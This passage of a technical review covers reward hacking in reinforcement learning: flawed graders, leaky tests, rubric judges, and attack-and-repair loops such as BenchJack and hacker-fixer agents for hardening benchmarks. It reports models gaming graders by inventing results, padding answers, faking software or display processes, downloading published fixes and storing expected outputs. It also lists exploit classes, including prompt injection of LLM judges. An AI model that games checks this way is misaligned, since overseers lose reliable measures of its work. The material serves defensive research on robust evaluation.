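The problems in Egashira and colleagues' experiment were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models initially got about 20% right. The researchers trained them for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and scored every output with a correct grader as well as the faulty one.

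Both models did more than add the keyword to their usual answers. With "Certainly", Qwen opened with that word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the result, in one example answering −33.054 instead of 79.637. Training reinforced this bad method along with the word "python".

To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take all outputs that contain the trigger, calculate the advantage each would have received from a correct grader, and average them:

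C(t) = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain trigger t

If a group of four outputs has one correct output, that output has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If a phrase appears once in the correct output and once in a wrong one, C is about 0.58. A negative C means that outputs with the phrase tend to be worse than the rest of their group.

They then took three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's outputs. They trained OLMo separately on about 60 of them, giving full marks to any output that contained the chosen phrase. Common phrases with a negative C led to collapse. Phrases with a positive C led to a plateau, because the model soon used the phrase in every attempt, so every attempt got full marks and there was nothing left to learn from. Rarer phrases with a negative C tended to die out as the model improved, and did no harm.

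Gupta and Joshi summarise this as a product, in which the loss of accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately and never multiply them. Their four published examples show why the product needs care:

| Phrase that earned full marks | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final true score |
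|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |

When two phrases had the same sign, the one with the larger product (ignoring the sign) did more harm, but this ranking fails for phrases with different signs. The harmless phrase has a lower product than two phrases that held the model back, and the phrase with the largest product did far less damage than "reason step by". It is safer to use the sign to predict the kind of harm and the frequency to judge how likely it is.

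Frequency matters because a phrase can earn credit only when it appears. If the model writes "let me verify" in 5.9% of its outputs, about 22% of groups of four contain it at least once. For "reason step by", the figure is about 42%. However, each result comes from a single run, and all the phrases were fairly common, so the results are weak evidence about a trigger that appears once in 10,000 outputs.

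The worst phrase in the table, "Reason step by", comes from the prompt, which asked the model to reason step by step. The trained model ended up repeating the prompt over and over. The trivial probes would have caught this problem, because a probe that copied the prompt would have received full reward.

### When the same flaw does no harm

A trigger that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. When "python" earned the false reward a random 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was almost as good as with a correct grader.

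Honest attempts at the problems may have come to receive more reward than the half-reliable trigger. A wrong answer with "python" received 0.5 on average, and honest attempts receive more than that once the model solves more than half the problems. They can never receive more than a trigger that is always rewarded. This is likelier than Gupta and Joshi's explanation, that the half-reliable trigger's conditional advantage is too low. Their explanation can't be quite right, because conditional advantage uses a correct grader's verdicts and so doesn't depend on how often the faulty grader rewards the trigger.

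This doesn't make a floor of 50% safe. The experiment's grader accepted or rejected each output at random, but a real grader may accept the same output every time on half the tasks.

The starting model matters too. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw had no effect. But "Certainly" hindered it more than it did the base model, and a grader that accepted roughly correct answers made it collapse, whereas the base models only plateaued.

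A lower error rate isn't always better, either. One of the graders accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one. When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range to cover errors on only one side, the grader accepted fewer wrong answers, but the final result was worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

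### Leaky tests that cost little accuracy

Keywords planted in a grader are artificial, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the false positives in a real test suite. Zhang examined whether training on tests that accept wrong programs does any damage, a question that Rajan's audit of coding tasks left open.

MBPP is a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 problems for 400 steps with GRPO, using the original tests as the reward for one set and only the extra tests for the other. Each set had five runs, all starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct.

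The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on unseen problems graded with the extra tests. The 95% upper bound on this loss was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

Zhang had also audited the tests before training, by drawing 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counting how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The results closely predicted which problems would produce false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across problems. On problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, Zhang judged 47.57% to have real bugs, and most of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests or similar causes. Zhang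 says the audit measures "exposure, not final damage".

The false positives also didn't become more common during training, making up about 15% of rewarded programs at both the start and the end. This is partly because GRPO gives every accepted program in a group the same advantage, so training doesn't favour the wrong ones over the correct ones. Wrong programs get all the credit only when the group has no correct program, which happened in about 12% of the groups with any accepted program. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and training didn't make the models converge on any one of them. On the problem that produced the most bugs, all 55 buggy programs were different.

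The contrast with "python" probably depends on whether one habit works on many tasks. Writing "python" earned a reward on every sum, so each success made the model more likely to do it on the next. A program that happens to pass three weak tests for one problem earns no reward on another. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the results in a similar way, grouping leaky tests with wrong answer keys as errors that the model can't turn into a strategy. Such errors can still lower the model's score. In one study they cite, replacing answer keys with the model's own wrong answers lowered it by 1.5 points when a tenth of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were.

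Training also improved Zhang's models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on unseen MBPP problems, so a leak couldn't reduce the gain by much. By comparison, training with a clean grader raised Egashira's Qwen model from about 20% to over 85%. Zhang's result therefore shouldn't reassure anyone planning a long run meant to teach a model a lot.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, and false rewards didn't grow in either. They also didn't grow in new runs of 800 steps, although for one of the models the test was too weak to rule out a slow rise. These experiments didn't include larger models or longer programs.

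### Testing graders on a probe grid

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the damage itself. They chose a task about access-control rules because a program could calculate the true score of every output. A rule list allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contains passwords. The model sees the decision and has to explain it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can work out exactly which features settled each decision. The true score is roughly an F1 score that compares those features with the ones the explanation cites.

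They then made seven kinds of worse grader. One checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. Another checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that cites all ten features always passes, even if some are unnecessary.

Before training, they ran each grader on six kinds of prepared text:

- a correct explanation
- half of a correct explanation
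- an explanation that cites every feature
- the decision with no reasons
- an explanation of the wrong decision
- an explanation that cites only irrelevant features

They used the scores to calculate the grader's selection error, s, which is the probability that the grader gives the worse of two texts the higher score, with ties counting as half. A perfect grader has an s of 0, and one whose scores don't distinguish better texts from worse ones has an s of 0.5. They also recorded whether the grader's scores were too high or too low on average.

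Finally, they trained a 4B model for 150 steps against each grader, and defined damage as how far its true score ended below the average of runs with the exact grader. In the first set of 13 runs, the damage was close to

damage ≈ β × s × u

where u is the share of training steps in which the outputs in a group received different rewards, since the others teach nothing. The best-fitting β was 1.81 for graders that scored too high and 0.77 for graders that scored too low. Five of the runs show how well this works:

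| What the grader measures | s | u | Predicted damage | Actual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | 0.547 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Whether the explanation cites all of a real reason | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 0.453 | 0.087 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| The true score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.192 | 1.000 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
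| The true score, with an LLM identifying the cited features | 0.090 | 0.827 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The models trained on the first two graders learned to pad their explanations. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which only three mattered, and the grader gave it 1.00 when its true score was 0.55. The grader that checked only the decision had by far the highest selection error, and testing it with a bare decision would have exposed the problem immediately. But it did slightly less harm than the first two graders. Nearly every output stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the rewards in a group were equal and the model learned nothing.

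Arunkumar and colleagues report an R² of 0.94 for the graders that scored too high and 0.90 for the others. These figures make the prediction look stronger than it is because they measure the fit against zero damage. The usual calculation, which measures it against the average, gives 0.72 and 0.78. The researchers also calculated the values of s for this fit after training had finished and took u from the completed runs, although they suggest that a short pilot could estimate u.

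A second set of runs, with different software and two models of about 4B parameters, was a fairer test. The grader that rewarded padding did some damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. Graders that scored too high again did more harm for the same selection error. But the damage was much smaller. The new values of β were 0.565 and 0.175, so the original formula would have overestimated the damage three- to fourfold. Five attempts to explain the difference failed. A designer can use the grid to choose between graders, but can't yet use it to predict how much a given grader will reduce accuracy.

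### Wrong credit that grew during training

All these checks score a fixed set of outputs, but training changes what the model writes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracked this change in a 7B model trained to answer medical and science questions. Either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) decided which rubric criteria each answer met. Every 25 steps, three frontier models checked the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

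With the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The study found that the number of wrong credits grew along with their share. The share alone can rise just because fewer right credits appear. For example, if 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first and 39 of 60 are wrong later, the share rises from 39% to 65% but the number stays the same. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

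Testing the graders before training would have identified the better one but understated the difference between them. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak grader wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts, compared with 4.8% for the strong grader. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 5.5%. Over the training runs, the weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one.

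The kinds of mistake hardly changed. The graders credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, implied something without saying it, or mentioned something merely related. A designer could have found all three mistakes in the untrained model's answers. Unlike the bugs in Zhang's programs, these mistakes reward touching on as many relevant topics as possible, which works on almost any question. That is probably why they became more common while the bugs did not. Each setting had only one training run, but the increase was about the same in 14B and 32B models.

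### Ranking what the probes find

A designer with a long list of accepted bad outputs can rank them by how much reward they earn, how often the starting model writes them and how easily training could spread them.

For reward, the figure to use is the share of tasks on which the output beats the model's own average.

To estimate how often an output appears, the designer samples the model that training will start from, using the same prompts and settings as training. Egashira and colleagues sampled 10,240 outputs. Each of their training runs produced 128,000 outputs, 256 per step. If training didn't change an output's frequency, one that the starting model writes 5% of the time would appear about 13 times in every step, and one that it writes once in 10,000 times would appear about 13 times in the whole run. An output that is missing from a sample of 10,240 could still have a rate of about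 0.03%, which would mean nearly 40 appearances in the run.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can make a model produce reward hacks more often. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from another model's outputs, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

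Ease of learning is the hardest to measure. A model learns a trick more easily if the same output works on many tasks, or if it can reach that output gradually and earn a little more reward at each step. Even then, the timing is hard to predict. In another study in the survey, researchers planted eight biases in LLM judges. Models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. The biases less related to the task took longer.

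Applied to some of the failures from earlier sections, the ranking looks like this:

| Accepted output | Reward | Frequency at the start | How easily it spreads | When to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thought process:" sent to a judge that accepts it | Full marks on most questions | High, as the opening of a real answer | Easily, since the model only has to stop early | Before training |
| Extra relevant items in an answer graded by a rubric | A little for each item | High | Easily, one item at a time | Before training |
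| A program that exits before the tests run | Full marks on every task | Low, unless the prompt or earlier training mentions it | Easily once found | Before training |
| A wrong program that passes one task's weak tests | Full marks on one task | Sometimes high on that task | Poorly, since it earns nothing elsewhere | Worst test suites first |
| The elaborate string that topped AlpacaEval | Very high | Almost zero | Poorly, unless parts of it also earn reward | Last |

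Zhang estimates that fixing the 18 weakest of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

None of these studies identifies a frequency below which a flaw is safe. If a flaw takes ten minutes to fix, it makes sense to fix it whatever its rank.

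## Attackers that search for exploits before training

In one task in SETA, a large public collection of command-line tasks, an agent must set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An agent that does nothing would presumably fail the tests. But when researchers told capable models to pass them without doing the work, the models did so in three unrelated ways, by faking the required software, the running display process, or the program that reports the resolutions.

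A fixed list of probes wouldn't include these outputs, because they depend on what this task's tests check. A developer can look for them by giving an AI agent the task and telling it to get full marks without doing the task. If the agent succeeds, the developer repairs the grader and repeats the attack. This takes more resources than running a probe, and a failed attack shows only that this attacker found no exploit in that number of attempts.

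### How many tasks an attacker can cheat on

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* reports such attacks on five sets of command-line tasks. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) saw the instructions but not the grader's code. An LLM judge read every attempt that passed and discarded the quarter that were real solutions. That left 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) on which at least one model cheated successfully. The researchers checked 49 of these by hand and found no mistakes.

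The exact share of hackable tasks is uncertain. The total of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice because the sets overlap. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset with the same number of successful attacks (3,632) and lists 331 hackable tasks. Zeng and colleagues later counted 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860 (22%). The share also depends on the attacker, since a stronger model more than doubled it in Rajan's tests.

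Bercovich and colleagues sorted the attacks into overlapping categories. About 62% were hollow implementations, which pass the tests but contain no real logic, and 29% made up the expected output. Fifteen percent read the grader's code or an answer key, and 12% replaced programs or libraries on the system.

Hollow implementations resemble the stubs from earlier sections, but a generic stub would have missed many of them because passing output must contain whatever that task's tests check for, such as the three resolutions. A probe that writes made-up values into a file with the expected structure would catch some of these cases.

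### BenchJack

BenchJack, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, attacks whole benchmarks and can read their code. It uses a coding agent in three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent finds the scoring code, lists the tasks and works out where an agent's output reaches the grader.
2. **Flaw scan.** It searches for eight classes of flaw and records each one's location, severity and affected tasks.
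3. **Exploit construction.** It writes an attack, runs it through the benchmark's normal entry point and improves it. The attack may use only information and actions that a model would have during an ordinary run.

The eight classes are:

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can change the environment in which the grader runs |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
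| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs something the agent wrote as code |
| Prompt injection | An LLM judge treats the output as instructions |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts text that merely contains the expected words |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code skips or mishandles a check |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a result that the agent could have written |
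| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. Trivial outputs are best at revealing weak string matching and logic gaps, such as the missing comparison that let an empty object pass every FieldWorkArena task. But the main flaws in eight of the ten benchmarks were poor isolation, misplaced trust or code execution, which an empty or constant reply doesn't test. In the other two, WebArena and MLE-bench, the agent could also reach the answers.

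These scores come from an attacker that had read the code, not from a model in training.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. The patches stopped almost all of the original attacks, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The team continued with those four (AgentBench, OSWorld, WebArena and SWE-bench Pro). Within three rounds of attack and repair, the share fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena.

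The other benchmarks had design problems that patches couldn't fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. It therefore makes sense to separate the two before running repeated attacks.

BenchJack's checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions for developers who prefer to check a benchmark by hand. Besides the null agent, its tests include:

- sending the answer-cleaning code inputs that should not match, and keeping such inputs in the grader's own tests
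- asking of every input the grader reads, "what if the agent controlled this?"
- attacking the whole pipeline, from the setup of the task to the final score

### Repairs that reject honest work

The simplest way to stop every attack is to reject every output. The hacker-fixer loop guards against this by adding a third agent:

1. A hacker has up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task.
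2. A fixer reads the successful attack and edits the grader to reject it.
3. A solver tries the task honestly. If it fails, the loop undoes the edit and the fixer tries again.

The loop ends when all three attacks fail or after ten rounds. The hacker can read the grader's code for most of them, which helps a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might find without seeing the code. On one GPU task, hackers with the code twice used an exploit that had not appeared in any of 49 attacks without the code.

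Gemini 3 Flash played both the hacker and the fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired graders. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the repairs reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 39% to 17%. When the researchers gave it descriptions of known exploits, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. On KernelBench, the rate fell to zero from 76% without the descriptions and from 62% with them, though the researchers tested only one task because all the tasks at that level use the same grader.

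The repaired graders also rejected honest attempts more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts passed the original Terminal-Bench graders 76.1% of the time and the repaired ones 65.2% of the time. One repaired grader, for a task to fix a regression program, rejected solutions that had legitimately changed the quantity being minimised.

On KernelBench, the researchers saved computation by using one reference solution in place of the solver. The final grader rejected all the test attacks, but it also rejected every honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 because it blocked a standard way of loading GPU code that the reference solution never used. After the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed, it corrected the grader, which then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's while still rejecting the attacks.

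Some tasks can't be repaired this way. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. The designer has to change the infrastructure or drop the task.

The researchers spent roughly $5,000 on model calls for all their repairs, comparisons and tests.

### Using a weaker model to prepare for a stronger one

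During training, a model may become better at finding exploits than the attacker that tested its environments. Zeng and colleagues (October 2026) studied this problem by having GPT-5.6-Luna repair graders and having Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, attack them.

They first moved each grader into a separate sandbox, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, the shares of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded were:

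| State of the graders | Attacks without the grader's code | Attacks with the grader's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Against attackers without the code, the separate sandbox produced about two thirds of the improvement. The first two rounds reduced the success rate by another 12 percentage points, and the remaining 13 rounds by only 6.

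The attacks that still worked without the code were concentrated in 18 tasks, where about two thirds of attempts succeeded. Dropping those tasks would eliminate every such attack that Opus 5 found.

The high success rate when Opus 5 could see the grader's code is still worrying. A model in training doesn't normally see that code, but it can make thousands of attempts, whereas Opus 5 had three per task under each condition. The risk during a long run could therefore be higher than 12.1%, although a model in training, unlike Opus 5, isn't told to cheat.

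The results were weaker on 155 automatically generated SETA tasks, a kind that large training sets often contain. Opus 5's success rate without the code fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and it could still cheat on half the tasks.

Three checks kept the repairs from rejecting much honest work. A model reviewed each edit, the system replayed known good solutions, and a solver made a fresh attempt. Without these checks, the final acceptance rate for honest attempts was 71.2% instead of 91.2%. In one case, an edited grader accepted all 11 saved solutions but failed the fresh attempt because the grader no longer received a file that the new solution needed. The fixer then corrected the mistake.

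Model calls for the full process cost an average of $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, not counting some calls to judges and reviewers. At $1.45 each, 10,000 tasks would cost $14,500. For comparison, Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two MiMo-V2.6 models.

Neither study trained a model on the repaired graders, so the results don't show how much reward hacking the repairs would prevent. Reports from two large training runs give some idea of what hacking can remain.

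### MiMo-V2.6: attacks until none succeeded

*MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) reports that agents in Xiaomi's bug-repair tasks repeatedly looked up the published fix instead of working it out. The developers removed build logs, leftover compiled files and any project history later than the bug. They also restricted network access so that agents couldn't download the repaired version.

The developers then gave a hack agent examples of cheating from earlier experiments and had it search for exploits. It found many that they had neither seen in training nor fixed during the clean-up. After each repair, the agent attacked again and often found more weaknesses. The developers stopped when it could no longer find an exploit in any environment.

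Some reward hacking still occurred in training, but the share of attempts that the developers confirmed as hacks stayed below 2% throughout for both models. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about 500 per step. The true share may be higher, because the figure counts only confirmed cases.

A model grader compared the attempts on many of the coding tasks during training, and changed the reward of any confirmed hack to zero. Suppose that a group of 16 attempts contains four genuine solutions, one hack and 11 failures. MiMo-V2.6 doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the results before later adjustments are:

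| The hack | Average reward | Advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the grader | 0.31 | +0.69 |
| Confirmed by the grader | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Catching the hack therefore reverses its effect on training.

The developers also found that, without the model grader, their models increasingly wrote patches that suppressed errors, relaxed validation or added speculative code to improve their chances of passing the tests. Such patches make the software worse, but an attacker might not report them because they may still fix the bug and so aren't necessarily exploits.

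*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes similar precautions for another coding model. Before using a task, the model's developers required reference solutions to pass and do-nothing solutions to fail. They still observed cheating later and had to block actions in response. They also removed confirmed hacks from the training data.

### Avalon-M1: fixes during the run

Zarov and colleagues (November 2026) audited Avalon-M1's environments before training, then merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. Every one to three days, they examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. Their checks covered:

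- violations of basic rules, such as a session with two final results or an infinite reward
- sessions lost to crashes and infrastructure errors
- suspicious actions, such as opening the grader's files or downloading code from its original source
- the score clusters and best sessions described earlier

For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits and checked what it did. They confirmed every finding in the original logs before changing anything.

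The most common fault was leakage. In 60 environments, the model received some form of the reference, usually in feedback, metadata or an error message. SWE-rebench V2, a public set of coding tasks, named every hidden test whenever a submission failed. The fixed environments report only correctness, scores and counts.

In other environments, the agent could find the solution already written. In an open set of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, the project's main branch contained the finished implementation for 519 (19%). These may not be the tasks that MiMo-V2.6's hack agent cleared, but the leak shows how easily a solution can remain in a released dataset.

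When one exploit was blocked, agents often found another. After the team removed later history from the OpenSWE coding tasks, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit fetched the repository or its fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the others, so training on these rewards would strongly favour looking up the answer.

In another environment, where the task was to write a C compiler, one agent stored the correct outputs for the public test programs. Its table of answers scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest compiler. The environment already altered the programs to catch this, but the changes were superficial, and the table matched all 518 altered versions. With more thorough changes, the table failed on 98.6% of the altered versions. Zarov and colleagues consider the complete fix to be generating new programs for each build.

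### What would have found each fault sooner

Zarov and colleagues report that training exposed many of these types of fault before code review did. That doesn't mean that training was the only way to find them. Nobody has tested the old environments again, but the descriptions suggest some cheaper checks. An environment can appear in more than one row:

| Fault | Environments fixed | Check that would probably have shown it |
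|---|---|---|
| Part of the reference in the feedback | 60 | Any wrong answer, if someone reads what comes back |
| High scores for constant or copied answers | 16 | Constant, copying and random probes |
| Reward for extra tool calls or passive play | 11 | An agent that does nothing, and one that repeats a useless call |
| Solutions that the agent can find or download | 14 | A searching attacker |
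| Work passed to an existing program | 15 | A searching attacker |
| Stored answers | 2 | A searching attacker with plenty of time |
| Wrong references and impossible tasks | 34 | The reference solution, with someone checking failures |
| Sessions lost to system limits and crashes | 49 | A trial run at full scale |

Trivial probes could have helped find the feedback leaks even though their scores were zero. An empty patch would fail SWE-rebench V2's tests, and the reply would include the hidden tests' names. A designer should therefore save everything the model would see after each probe and search it for the reference answer, the grading criteria and the names of hidden tests. This search only finds leaks in the reply, so it would miss a solution in the project's history.

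An attacker that searches for exploits would probably have found many of those solutions, since MiMo-V2.6's hack agent found similar leaks. The attacker might also have found programs that passed their work to existing software, such as one agent's supposed Rust server, which started a server written in Python. With only three short attempts, it might not have tried to build the table of compiler answers, which took a lot of work.

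Attackers are less useful for finding graders that wrongly give zero, because they look for undeserved high scores. Zarov and colleagues warn that such zeros can be systematic rather than random. For example, if heavy tool use crashes a session and the environment reports a zero, training can teach the model to use fewer tools. The team's own safeguards also caused some wrong results, and 23 environments needed fixes for problems such as blocked honest programs or hidden results.

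Many of the crashes came from memory limits, stalled servers and large file transfers, which a single probe or attacker may never trigger. The smallest realistic test for these is probably a short trial with as many simultaneous sessions as the full run will use.
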